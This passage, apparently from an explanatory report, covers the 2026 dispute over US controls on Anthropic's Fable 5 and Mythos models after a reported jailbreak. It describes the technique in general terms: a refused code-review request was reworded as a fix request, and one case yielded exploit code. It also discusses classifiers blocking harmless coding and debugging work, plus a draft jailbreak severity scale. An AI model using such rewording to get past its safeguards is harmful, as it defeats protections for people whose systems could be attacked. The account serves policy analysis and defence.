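The government treated the report as proof of a security risk. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

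The government explained little of its technical reasoning in public. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. In July, a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

There is a reasonable technical argument for the government's view. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's software. Any good reason Fable 5 had to refuse to review the code therefore also applied to fixing it.

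Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". In her view, the request worked because it was defensive, and finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for people who protect computer systems. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (Willison, 2026).

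Anthropic took a position between the two. On 12 June it called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and said this was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the behaviour a borderline case. The company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a dangerous one would be less likely to get through. It called this a safety margin and said the Amazon technique had reached only into that margin.

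Anthropic also argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company had an interest in that result, but about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar argument and asked the government to lift the controls, according to Kahn.

The reworded request looks like a jailbreak under Wei and colleagues' 2023 definition. The model refused the original request for a review but answered the reworded one, and its fixes revealed much of what the review would have contained. The safeguard was inconsistent, but many other models would provide the information it blocked.

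Anthropic said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is harder to describe as purely defensive. Moussouris mentioned only scripts that tested the fixes. Both descriptions could be accurate, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack and see whether it still works. In its post on safeguards, Anthropic classes fixing simple or known flaws as harmless but says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The same code could fit either category, depending on who runs it and against what.

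### How the restriction ended

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

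Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Fable 5's filters had been strict from the start, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described them as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Anthropic said that even after it retuned the biology classifier in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a different model.

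The 99% figure applies to only one technique. Someone could ask for the same help in other words, and a classifier that blocked every such wording would also block most requests to repair code. No guard can solve this problem by analyzing the text better, because the text doesn't show whose code it is.

The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale combines four ratings:

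- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

Simple jailbreaks can be easy to use and easy to find. Anyone can paste in a persona prompt, and one that is already public gets the highest rating for discoverability. But a jailbreak that gives an attacker no added capability is rated 0 overall, however easy it is to use. The request to fix code would probably get that rating, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. The government could accept the same scale and still disagree with the rating, because it depends on which tools the assessor assumes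 an attacker already has.
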